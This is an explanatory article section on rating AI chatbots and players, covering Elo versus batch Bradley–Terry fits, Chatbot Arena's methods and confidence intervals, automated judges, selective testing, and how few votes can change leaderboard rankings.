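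Vector ratings have drawbacks besides needing more data. *A Practical Guide to the Multi-Dimensional Elo Rating System* (2026) reports that mElo routinely does worse than Elo in practice and suggests that faulty implementations are largely to blame. An ordinary Elo update cannot exceed K points, but an mElo update grows with the size of the opponent's vector, so ratings can explode or shrink towards zero. In the guide's two-player example, one player wins 60% of the games, but the vectors shrink until the forecast is 50%. This requires a natural step of 0.9, far larger than any chess federation uses. With a step of 0.115, equivalent to K = 20, the guide's formula predicts the same collapse only when the stronger player wins less than 51.4% of the games. The guide recommends dividing each update by a measure of the vectors' size.

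Players also can't all start with the same vector, because the updates then never reach most of the possible ratings. Random starting values solve this, but they make the results depend on the random draw. The numbers also have no meaning on their own, because rotating every player's vector (a, b) by the same angle leaves all forecasts unchanged. Two people can therefore get quite different vectors from the same games and both be right, so it would be hard for a federation to base titles on reaching a certain vector.

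### Checks to run on a set of ratings

The easiest check sorts games into bands by the players' rating gap before each game, such as 0–50 and 50–100 points, and compares the favourites' average forecast with their actual score in each band. In a band with 400 games and an average forecast of 64%, the standard error is √(0.64 × 0.36/400), or 2.4 percentage points. An observed score of 60% would therefore be weak evidence of a problem, and 55% would be strong evidence. If favourites score less than forecast in every band, the scale needs refitting. If the forecasts are accurate only for small gaps, the curve may have the wrong shape.

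Passing this check is not enough. In rock-paper-scissors every gap is zero, every forecast is 50%, and the observed average is 50% too.

The next step is therefore to look at individual pairs. For each pair, calculate

(actual wins − expected wins) / √(sum of p(1 − p) over their games),

where p is the forecast for each game from a batch fit. If the model holds, most values lie between −2 and 2. In the earlier example, A beat B 64 times in 100, B beat C 64 times and A beat C 70 times, while the best fit gave 61.7, 61.7 and 72.3. The three values are 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, well within the range of luck. At the same percentages, it would take about 560 games per pair before the misfit became significant at the 5% level. Sports leagues rarely have so many games between the same opponents, so a failure to find misfit there means little.

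With many pairs, some results will differ greatly from the ratings' predictions by chance, so it is more useful to check whether the large differences share a cause. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, did this with 1.8 million Arena votes by grouping pairs of related chatbots. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%, a difference of about eight standard errors. Across the data, the log-odds between versions of one model were 1.37 times as large as the ratings implied, and those between different sizes were 1.26 times as large. Voters may find near-copies easier to compare because they differ in only a few details, but the votes don't establish the reason.

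Allowing for these family relationships changed chatbots' ratings by only 2.2 Elo points on average and left the ranking almost unchanged, since about 89% of votes were between unrelated models. Vector ratings, which rely on the votes alone to detect such patterns, improved the log-score on new votes by at most 0.0002. To test whether a new version beats the old one, Bakshi and colleagues recommend comparing them directly. They estimate that about 260 decisive votes between the two measure the win rate to within 3 percentage points, while votes against other opponents leave an error of 2.5 points no matter how many are collected.

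To look for cycles, add up the observed log-odds around loops of three players. For the earlier A, B and C this gives

ln(64/36) + ln(64/36) + ln(30/70) = 0.30,

with a standard error of 0.37, so the sum is compatible with zero. Counting apparent cycles without standard errors is misleading. If three equal players each play one game against the other two, they form a cycle a quarter of the time, and 129 chatbots make almost 350,000 possible triples. It is safer to simulate results from the fitted ratings with the real schedule, refit the ratings, and see how often the simulated loops deviate from zero as much as the real ones.

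Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, developed a formal test of the whole model and set its threshold by shuffling the data instead of simulating. If every pair of n players meets k times, the smallest departure from the model that such a test can reliably detect is proportional to 1/√(nk). Xing found that Arena votes contain more cyclic structure than sampling noise would produce.

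## Rating AI systems from human and automated judgements

Chess federations in 1960 needed a rule that an official could apply by hand after each event. Organisations that rate AI systems keep every vote on a computer, so they can either update the ratings after each vote or fit them to all the votes at once. The two methods can give different ratings from the same votes.

### Order dependence

Suppose two chatbots start at 1500, K is 32, and each wins one of their two comparisons. The first winner rises to 1516 and the other falls to 1484. The lower-rated chatbot then gains 17.5 points for winning the second comparison, so it finishes 3 points ahead. A batch fit rates the two equally, because it ignores the order of the results.

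Longer streaks make the difference much larger. If one chatbot wins the first ten comparisons and the other wins the next ten, the later winner finishes 130 points ahead. This may be reasonable for chess players, since recent games are better evidence of current strength. But a language model with fixed weights doesn't improve between votes, so the order of its results carries no information about its strength.

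By the earlier formulas, when K is 32, the gap between two settled ratings has a standard deviation of 75 points, and the expected log-score of each forecast increases by about 0.023. For a batch fit to the dataset of 129 chatbots and 1.37 million votes, the corresponding increase is about 0.00005 if the chatbots don't change.

### Why Chatbot Arena switched

Chatbot Arena began with running Elo updates in May 2023 and changed to a batch Bradley–Terry fit that December. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* update explains why. The ratings had fluctuated considerably, and no value of K kept them stable while letting new models rise quickly. LMSYS therefore ran the Elo update on 1,000 random orderings of the votes and combined the results. This steadied the ratings, but the confidence intervals from the same runs were too wide because they measured the noise in a single run rather than in the combined ratings.

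LMSYS argued that a batch fit suited chatbots better than chess players because it had the full history of comparisons and most models stay the same after release. Because the fit assumes fixed strength, LMSYS stopped pooling different versions of a model. Rated separately, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 1201 and the June version 1152, a gap that implies a 57% win rate for the older version. LMSYS suspected that its users might have changed in the meantime, or that the older version had missed comparisons with newer rivals, so it brought that version back. After 1,000 new votes, the older version was still performing well.

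The new method hardly changed the average ratings or the ranking. It mainly improved the confidence intervals, correctly making them wider for new models with few votes.

LMSYS continued to call the results "Arena Elo" ratings, though they came from a batch fit and were not updated after each vote. Many other published "Elo" scores for AI systems are also batch fits converted to Elo's scale.

### Scores, intervals and ranks on Arena

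Arena still uses a batch fit. Its current software, described in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, reweights the votes so that models with fewer comparisons are treated fairly. It also calculates confidence intervals from a formula, whereas the older software used the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the votes at random, refits the ratings, and measures how much the ratings vary. The new software is more than 30 times as fast.

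LMArena illustrates the software with votes it released in July 2025. The table shows four of the ten models in the example, and the last column is based only on those ten.

| Model | Score | 95% interval | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1124 | 1118–1131 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March preview | 1098 | 1082–1114 | 2 | 2–6 |
| Grok 4 | 1093 | 1078–1108 | 3 | 2–8 |
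| o3 | 1079 | 1073–1086 | 4 | 2–9 |

The raw rank is a model's position when Arena sorts all models by score. The rank spread is the range from a model's best possible rank to its worst, given the models' intervals. The best is 1 plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. The worst is 1 plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. For o3, only Gemini 2.5 Pro's interval lies entirely above, and eight other models have intervals that reach above 1073, the bottom of o3's interval, so the spread is 2 to 9.

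Arena considers two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, which is too loose. In the same example, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick has an interval of 1059 to 1075, entirely below Grok 4's. But its best possible rank is 4, which is within Grok 4's rank spread, so Arena counts the two as tied.

Two models' ratings can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. The intervals of the Gemini preview and o3 overlap slightly, but the 18-point difference between their ratings is 2.1 times its standard error if the two errors are independent. Calculating the standard error of the difference is a better way to compare two models than checking whether their intervals overlap.

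### When running updates still make sense

A batch fit gives misleading results when a system changes without a new name. Companies can alter a hosted model without notice, and a fit to its full history then averages the old behaviour with the new. Evaluators can treat each version as a new competitor or discard old votes. In July 2026, for example, Arena limited Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards to votes cast since the first of that month.

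Both remedies require knowing when the change happened, but a running update does not. With K = 32, its time constant is about 22 votes, so roughly 65 votes remove 95% of a moderate error. However, the running update leaves the permanent noise described above in the ratings.

Running updates also suit a steady stream of new competitors, such as a training run that produces a new version of an agent every hour. A few dozen games give each newcomer an approximate rating, and each game changes only the ratings of its two players. A batch fit would produce more accurate ratings from the same games, but it would also revise the ratings of agents that stopped playing long ago. Running updates are preferable mainly when refitting is too slow, when nobody keeps the old results, or when past ratings have to stay as published.

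### Tests of Elo against batch fits

Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Unraveled*, compared Elo, Glicko, a batch Bradley–Terry fit and a method based on random walks between models. They used 244,978 Chatbot Arena votes on 57 models, with 954 to 30,416 votes per model, and a balanced set of 2,858 votes on 11 models.

They first looked at every triple of models in which the first beat the second in most of their comparisons, and the second likewise beat the third. The batch fit ranked the models in that order in 77% of the Arena triples, compared with 68% for Elo. To test prediction, they fitted each method to three quarters of the votes and tested it on the rest. Elo did best on the Arena votes, with an F1 score of 0.90, compared with 0.88 for Glicko and 0.82 for the batch fit. On the balanced set, all four methods scored 0.87 or 0.88.

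These F1 scores are hard to interpret. For each pair of models, the score is twice the smaller of the expected and actual numbers of wins, divided by the sum of the two numbers. A method that predicts 50 wins out of 100 when the actual number is 60 gets 0.91, even though its prediction doesn't indicate which model is better. The log-score would have been more informative.

The batch fit's poor result is also suspicious. A batch fit reproduces every model's total wins, so its predicted totals for a random quarter of the votes should also be nearly right. Daynauth and colleagues report that the fit overestimated GPT-4 Turbo, and they attribute this to a known problem of logistic regression with rare events. But GPT-4 Turbo lost 3,979 of its 16,267 decisive comparisons, so its losses were not rare. A mismatch in the scale or in the treatment of ties seems a more likely cause.

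They recommended against Elo despite its good F1 score, because its results depended heavily on K and on the order of the votes. The best K was below 32, the value commonly used in earlier work on language models. They also found that two sets of 10,000 random orderings could rank the same two models differently. Models that swap places in this way must be practically tied, because at their K of 25, an average over 10,000 orderings has a random error of less than one point.

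Tang and colleagues later found that Elo with a shrinking step predicted Arena votes about as well as four other methods, so running updates can predict well if the step suits the data. For models that don't change, a batch fit is still the better default, because it needs no K and its result doesn't depend on the order of the votes.

### Why points differ between leaderboards

In December 2023, GPT-4 Turbo had an Arena rating of 1217. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much later model, has 1124 in the Arena-Rank example. The two lists have different zero points, so the lower rating doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro is worse. An organiser can fix the zero point by holding one model, called the anchor, at a constant score. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chatbot Arena fixed Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct at 1114.

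The paper also gives a conversion formula that multiplies the fitted strengths by 400, but it writes the model in natural-log units, for which the correct factor is 173.7. Anyone who combines the two formulas as printed will make every rating gap 2.3 times too wide.

Aligning the anchor and the unit isn't enough if the judges differ. Suppose that voters choose at random 30% of the time and otherwise follow the Bradley–Terry model. A 200-point lead should give a 76% chance of winning, but the observed win rate is

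0.7 × 0.76 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.68,

which corresponds to a lead of only 132 points. The shrinkage also depends on the size of the gap:

| True gap | Gap implied by the votes |
|---|---|
| 100 points | 69 points |
| 200 points | 132 points |
| 400 points | 226 points |
| Unlimited | 301 points |

If 30% of votes are random, even a perfect model loses half of those votes, so no model can win more than 85% of the time. Rescaling all the ratings by a single factor cannot exactly correct for this. The measured gap between two models also depends on which models are compared. Two models 500 points apart would appear 255 points apart if voters compared them directly. If the only comparisons ran through a chain of models spaced 100 points apart, they would appear 345 points apart.

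The questions also affect the gap between two models' ratings, so the same two models can be further apart on one Arena leaderboard than on another. If a request is so easy that every chatbot handles it well, votes on the answers will be close to random. Arena's expert category contains only the hardest 5.5% or so of prompts, and Arena reports that it separates models more sharply than its larger category of hard prompts.

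How ties are counted also changes the scale. If a model wins 76% of the decisive votes and a fifth of all votes are ties, dropping the ties gives a gap of 200 points, while counting them as half-wins gives 154. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into comparisons. These votes include no ties, and their prompts tend to be longer and harder. Both differences would tend to widen the gaps. Arena warned that scores might shift slightly as it added older votes of this kind.

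A different automated judge can even change the order of the models. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, describe a case on the Arena-Hard benchmark, where judges compare each model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. Gemini 2.5 won 79.0% of comparisons and came second with one judge, but won 49.1% and came eighth with another. The stated margins of error were only 2 to 2.5 percentage points. The change of judge moved Gemini 2.5 from about 230 rating points ahead of the opponent to 6 points behind.

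The difference between a score on one leaderboard and a score on another is therefore meaningless. Models that appear on both leaderboards can provide an approximate conversion, but only for similar models and only while the judges, prompts and treatment of ties stay the same.

### Automated judges and the human scale

Developers often want to know how their model would score with human voters before they have any votes. Kargi and Salinas tested whether automated judges could estimate that score. They took human votes on 55 models from Chatbot Arena and had each of eight language models judge about 25,000 comparisons of the same kind. The judges graded each answer from 1 to 10 on six criteria, and saw every pair in both orders to limit position bias. The answer with the higher average grade won.

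Seven of the eight judges ranked the models much as humans did, with rank correlations between 0.93 and 0.98, and the eighth had a correlation of 0.87. The distances between models were much less accurate. A model's rating differed from its human rating by 45.9 points on average, with averages for individual judges ranging from 27.5 to 63.4. The judges usually rated strong models too high and weak ones too low.

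Unlike random votes, which shrink the scale, these judges stretched it. If people split 60 to 40 on a pair of answers, a judge that consistently grades one answer slightly higher records a full win for it every time. Kargi and Salinas attribute the stretching mainly to this loss of information about the size of the advantage. When the judge and the human voter both chose a winner, they agreed only 53% of the time if the difference in grades was small, but 85% if it exceeded four points.

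Their correction replaces each win or loss with a probability,

probability that the first answer wins = L(b × difference in grades),

and leaves the Bradley–Terry fit unchanged. The constant b comes from human votes on other models, so the method needs no human votes on the model under test. For one judge b was 0.50. An answer one grade ahead then counts as 62% of a win, and an answer four grades ahead as 88%.

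This reduced the average error across the eight judges from 45.9 to 17.9 points, with reductions of 39% to 73% for individual judges. The ranking barely changed. Like Szczecinski's β, the correction mostly adjusts the scale, but it does so before the fit instead of afterwards.

The study also put an interval around each predicted human rating. An ordinary bootstrap interval doesn't suffice, because it measures only how the rating would vary with other votes from the same judge. Kargi and Salinas used conformal prediction, which sets the width of an interval from the errors on cases whose true answers are known:

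1. Take a set of models with both human and automated ratings.
2. For each, divide the error in the automated rating by its bootstrap standard error.
3. Find the ratio that all but roughly a tenth of these models stay below. With the 27 calibration models in the study, this was the second-largest ratio.
4. For a new model, extend the interval by this ratio times its own standard error in each direction.

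In repeated random splits, the resulting 90% intervals contained the human rating of between 92% and 96% of the remaining models, depending on the judge. The probability correction reduced the typical interval width from between 132 and 261 points to between 74 and 143 points. Even 74 points is more than the 63 that separate the first and tenth models in the Arena-Rank example. An automated rating can therefore show which group of models a new model belongs to, but usually not its place within the group.

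The 90% guarantee also depends on new models resembling the earlier ones. It can fail for a new family of models or a different mix of prompts. The correction doesn't remove a judge's bias toward models from its own family.

*JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger error from a similar method. Its open-source tool also turns grades into probabilities, but with b fixed at 0.3. The tool judged 2,000 comparisons among 20 recent models, and its ratings differed from the human ones by 54 points on average. An error of 54 points would make the forecast for an even match 58% instead of 50%.

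Sample size probably explains part of the difference between the studies. With about 200 comparisons per model, random variation alone would give a standard error of about 25 points if every verdict were a win or a loss. With roughly 900, as in the other study, it would be about 12. The 20 models were also stronger and more closely matched than those in many earlier studies, which makes them harder to rank. The JudgeArena judge that agreed best with human rankings had a rank correlation of 0.72 with them (95% interval 0.36 to 0.91).

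The automated judges agreed only weakly with individual votes, with a Cohen's kappa of at most 0.17, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When Lushtaku and colleagues judged 200 comparisons, their own agreement with the original voters was only 0.2. They write that the automated judges did better than this, but by their own figures the judges did worse. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from the task. Ratings can still be useful because random disagreements, unlike a shared bias, average out over many votes.

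They also warn that scores from different versions of their software will probably not be comparable. A developer who tracks a model over several months should rerun the older models with the new version instead of reusing their old scores.

### Selective testing and uneven sampling

Confidence intervals assume that nobody chose which results to publish after seeing them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that Chatbot Arena broke this assumption by letting some companies test several unreleased variants in private and publish only the best one. The paper identified 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to the release of Llama 4.

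Picking the highest of several ratings favours luck as well as quality. After 1,000 votes against well-matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 11 points. If a company tests ten identical copies of a model this way, the highest rating will be about 17 points too high on average. If it tests variants that differ in quality, the winner will also tend to be a better model, so part of its lead will be real.

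Singh and colleagues simulated variants of differing strength, but they report the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. They also submitted two identical copies of their own model, Aya-Vision-8B, to Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score's interval extended about 20 points in each direction, so the 17-point difference is ordinary noise, but a company allowed to keep the higher score would have gained several places.

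In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena welcomed the feedback and promised to mark retired models and to state explicitly that every provider may test several variants. It also argued that the selection bias disappears quickly.

The part of a model's excess rating that is due to luck does shrink, provided that new votes keep arriving. If a model's first 1,000 votes made it look 17 points too strong, 3,000 fresh votes will reduce the excess to about 4 points. Using only the fresh votes would remove it at once. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, still allows companies to test several variants. However, Arena marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model has received enough votes after its release.

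Fresh votes don't help if a company has tuned its model to the tastes of Arena's voters. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on Arena-Hard, whose prompts come from Arena, but brought little benefit on other tasks. Such a model is better at winning Arena votes, so its rating is correct for Arena but misleading for anyone with different needs. Companies also had unequal access to this data. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%.

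Arena also sampled models unequally. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while no model from the smaller company Reka exceeded 3.3%. Unequal sampling makes some ratings less precise. It can also shift the ratings, because Arena votes fit the Bradley–Terry model only approximately.

Arena states that reweighting keeps its scores unbiased no matter how it samples models. Reweighting can compensate for pairs that voters saw too often or too rarely, but not for pairs that were never compared. It also cannot show how a model retired in 2024 would have performed on prompts from 2026. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing by April 2025, but Arena had officially listed only 47 of those 205 as retired.

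### How much a few votes can matter

Huang and colleagues tested how few votes they could remove to change the top of a leaderboard. Their method estimates each vote's effect on the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes, and refits the ratings to check the result. On Chatbot Arena, removing 2 of 57,477 votes put one version of GPT-4 Turbo ahead of another. In both votes, the version that moved up had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th.

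Such upsets have more influence than expected results, but two votes still have a tiny effect. For a model with 5,000 votes, removing one heavy upset changes the rating by about 0.13 points, while the standard error is about 5 points. The two versions must have had almost identical ratings, so the votes could not reliably rank one above the other even before any were removed.

If a model has n votes, removing about √n well-chosen upsets moves its rating by half the width of its 95% interval. For 10,000 votes, that is about 100 removals, or 1% of the votes. A leaderboard with close competitors will therefore always look fragile when votes are removed this way, even if every vote is honest.

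Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the test to reversing votes and adding new ones. These are the smallest changes that each study found for replacing the top competitor:

| Dataset | Votes | Removed, Huang and colleagues | Removed, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
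| Chatbot Arena, automated judge | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |

The two studies' counts differ by a factor of ten on WebDev Arena, where people compare websites built by AI. Neither method is guaranteed to find the smallest possible set, so the counts are upper limits. If a study reports a count of 179, fewer removals might still be enough to change the leaderboard.

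The ranking from MT-Bench, which has 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, was much more robust. Huang and colleagues think the likely reason is the quality of the questions and judges. But the test covers only six models, and the ranking would also be robust if the top model had a wide lead over the second, whoever judged. Rankings from automated judgements were not consistently more or less robust than those from human ones.

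Confidence intervals offer some protection against the removal of a few votes. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that removing 2 votes reversed the models ranked 22nd and 23rd on Chatbot Arena, but reversing them so clearly that their intervals no longer overlapped required removing 19. Across the datasets, this stricter test raised the number of removals needed about thirteenfold on average. Removing the most influential model from Chatbot Arena, along with its 6.2% of the votes, changed the positions of 28 models, one of them by ten places.

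These removals are a worst case, since votes don't normally disappear in the most damaging combination. Deliberate manipulation is a more realistic concern. Huang and colleagues cite one study in which a few hundred planted votes, out of 1.7 million, significantly changed the top of the ranking, and another in which replacing 10% of the votes with random answers moved two models by up to five places. Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns.

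### A checklist for published ratings

- Who judged the answers, and on what prompts? For an automated judge, look for the exact version and for a comparison with human ratings of similar models.
- Did the ratings come from running updates or a batch fit? For running updates, look for K and the order of the results. For a batch fit, check whether the systems could have changed during the period it covers.
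- How many points correspond to odds of ten to one, and which model or average fixes the zero point? Without both, a score can't be compared even with an older score from the same organisation.
- Did ties count as half-wins, have their own parameter, or drop out? The win rate that a gap implies may apply only to decisive votes.
- What does the interval cover? Most intervals cover only the random variation in votes, not a different judge, selective testing or a different set of opponents.
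- Has anyone compared the predicted win probabilities with votes that played no part in the fit? A correct ranking doesn't guarantee correct probabilities.
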